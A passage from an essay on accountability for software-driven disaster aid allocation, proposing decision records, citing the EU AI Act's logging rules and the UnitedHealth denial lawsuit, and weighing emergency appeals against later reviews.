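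The board that sets the rules is the least legally accountable. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for a policy choice, and American disaster law shields the federal government from claims over discretionary decisions. The board therefore answers mainly to voters, who can hold it accountable only if they know that it chose the objective. Saying that the coordinator "followed the system" would hide that choice, just as it hid the setting.

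### A record someone can check

An investigator could assign responsibility in this way only if the agency had kept records showing that a setting had removed the alternatives. The approved plan alone would not show this.

| Entry | In the generator region | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Options | All 15 plans within 10 percent of the best, with the three she saw marked | Software |
| Discarded options | The ten plans that the convoy limit removed, all serving C, and the two that the screen left out | Software |
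| Rules and settings | People helped, the 10 percent margin and the convoy limit, with who set each and when | Software and agency |
| Reason | One or two sentences on why this plan | Coordinator |
| Decider | Her name, the time and what her screen showed | Software |
| Appeal | Whom to call, and by when | Agency |

Software can fill in most of this instantly, so the coordinator needs perhaps a minute to write her reason. Having to write down why C gets nothing may also help her notice if she has no reason.

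The AI Act's logging rules require high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but they do not explicitly require a record of the options a system rejected. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since a family may not know for a year that there is anything to contest.

Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a fuller record, a dossier documenting each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. An agency would need a new public procedure for any update that in effect changed the rule being applied. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. No court has to follow this proposal, and an audit of average accuracy could miss a single bad setting. But an agency could reuse one dossier for thousands of decisions, which would take far less time than documenting the system again each night.

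A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows why the record must include unchallenged decisions. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used an AI program to deny necessary care, and that the program's error rate was 90 percent because nine in ten of the denials patients appealed were reversed. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. It could also be high, with most of the wronged patients never appealing. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the error rates, the Petrie-Flom Center reports.

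### Appeals during the emergency and reviews afterwards

An appeal can help the person who makes it only if it comes in time, but hearing it may delay help for others. Suppose an engineer reports, just before the trucks leave with (8, 4, 0), that most large buildings in A have backup power. If he is right, (8, 4, 0) would help only 640 people, while (2, 6, 4) would help 760.

Checking his claim takes an hour, and the outage will last four days. If he is wrong, holding all 12 generators costs 1,120 person-hours of power. If he is right, the check gains about 10,800 even after the delay. It is therefore worth making if the chance that he is right is above roughly 9 percent:

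1,120 / (1,120 + 10,760) ≈ 0.09

The coordinator can also reduce the harm from waiting by sending six generators at once, since both plans send at least two to A and four to B. Holding only the other six lowers the threshold to about 5 percent.

This calculation treats every hour of power as equally valuable, which is wrong for someone on an oxygen machine. It also allows for only one objection, and ten heard one after another could take ten hours. An agency can limit the delay by considering only new facts during the emergency and leaving objections to the rule itself for later, much as the San Diego hospitals planned to do. People who object to the rule then need a real chance to change it before the next emergency.

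The tolerable delay depends on which resource is scarce. Generators can start running while someone hears an objection, because a truck can move them the next day. A ventilator committee might spare a few minutes for a doctor with a new test result. The Swedish dispatchers had no time for appeals, so only a later review could examine their choices.

A later review allows time to gather evidence, but its remedies are weaker. Under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law, an applicant has 60 days to appeal a decision on federal aid, and the government has 90 days to answer. Those deadlines can work when the aid is money to repair a house. For the man in C, a review can only lead to compensation for his family, a corrected setting and a finding about who left it on.

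Reviewers also know the outcome, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. They should judge the coordinator by what her screen showed at the time, and the agency and the board by what they could have learned in the months before. The agency should not review itself, since it has an interest in finding that one person made one mistake. Reviewers should also look at similar decisions in which nobody died, because the same setting may have left out C in every earlier storm.
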